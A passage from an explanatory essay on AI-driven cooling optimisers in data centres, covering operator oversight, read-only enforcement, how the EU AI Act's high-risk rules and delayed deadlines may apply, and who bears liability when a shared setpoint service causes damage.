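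The staff's authority can still become nominal if they come to follow Prism's explanation of every alarm without checking it, because the software would then in effect control the plant. The site should also enforce Prism's read-only status itself, using an account without write permission or a data diode, since a label in the vendor's settings is easy to change.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could make some of these arrangements a legal duty. It imposes heavier obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws,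 the date is 2 August 2028.

Most cooling optimisers will probably fall outside the critical-infrastructure category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet. Its maker must intend it as a safety component, it must serve a listed kind of infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. An ordinary office building fails at least the second and third conditions. A designated data-centre company could meet both, so the classification of its cooling service would depend on what counts as a safety component.

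The European Commission's draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk do not mention cooling. In these examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that improve the centre's service quality and operations are not. A system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is also not high-risk, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. By the same reasoning, a cooling optimiser at a site with independent interlocks and a working fallback is probably not a safety component. The safeguards the owner keeps on site may therefore affect the service's legal status as well as the plant's safety.

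The road-traffic examples suggest that direct control also matters. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. In this respect, a service that writes setpoints is like the first system, and Prism is like the second.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can also count as a safety component because its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it for safety. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* notes that the draft guidelines exclude systems for comfort, convenience or optimisation whose failure is unlikely to cause that danger. An optimiser might not qualify for that exclusion if it could leave a data hall without cooling and the site has no independent protection.

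The guidelines were still a draft when these firms described them, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

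For systems that qualify as high-risk, the Act comes close to addressing the sceptics' concern about nominal authority. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limitations. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is almost a rule that names a responsible operator, although the organisation chooses the people. McCann FitzGerald notes that the delay left the substantive obligations unchanged.

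McCann FitzGerald explains that these duties don't apply to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, while public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Moving a service from giving advice to automatic control would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether daily retraining would count, since it changes the model but not the system's design.

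### Who answers for harm

Neither the December 2025 guidance nor the Commission's draft examples settle who pays when a shared system causes damage. In the earlier sensor example, the service kept sending 47°F after a technician recalibrated the sensor, and the water became too warm. If this spoiled a batch of medicine, it could be difficult to decide who should pay.

Everyone involved has a defence. The technician did the job properly. The vendor's model had learned to correct for a faulty sensor that the owner was responsible for maintaining. The owner had a range check, and 47°F was within the range. It seems fairest to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the loss most easily, but that could be either the owner, who could have sent a short message announcing the recalibration, or the vendor, who could have monitored the model's forecast error. The parties should therefore assign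 both tasks explicitly before the service starts.

They also need a record of who did what. If the service writes its setpoints through an operator's account, the log will record 47°F as the operator's choice. Giving the AI a separate identity, and logging the model version and the setpoint the plant actually used, would resolve much of any dispute over a setpoint.

Even a vendor that accepts the blame may pay little, because of liability caps or insolvency, and the owner then bears most of the loss. That is a strong reason for the owner, or an operator who works for the owner, to have the final say over the limits and over restarting the service, and to let anyone stop it.
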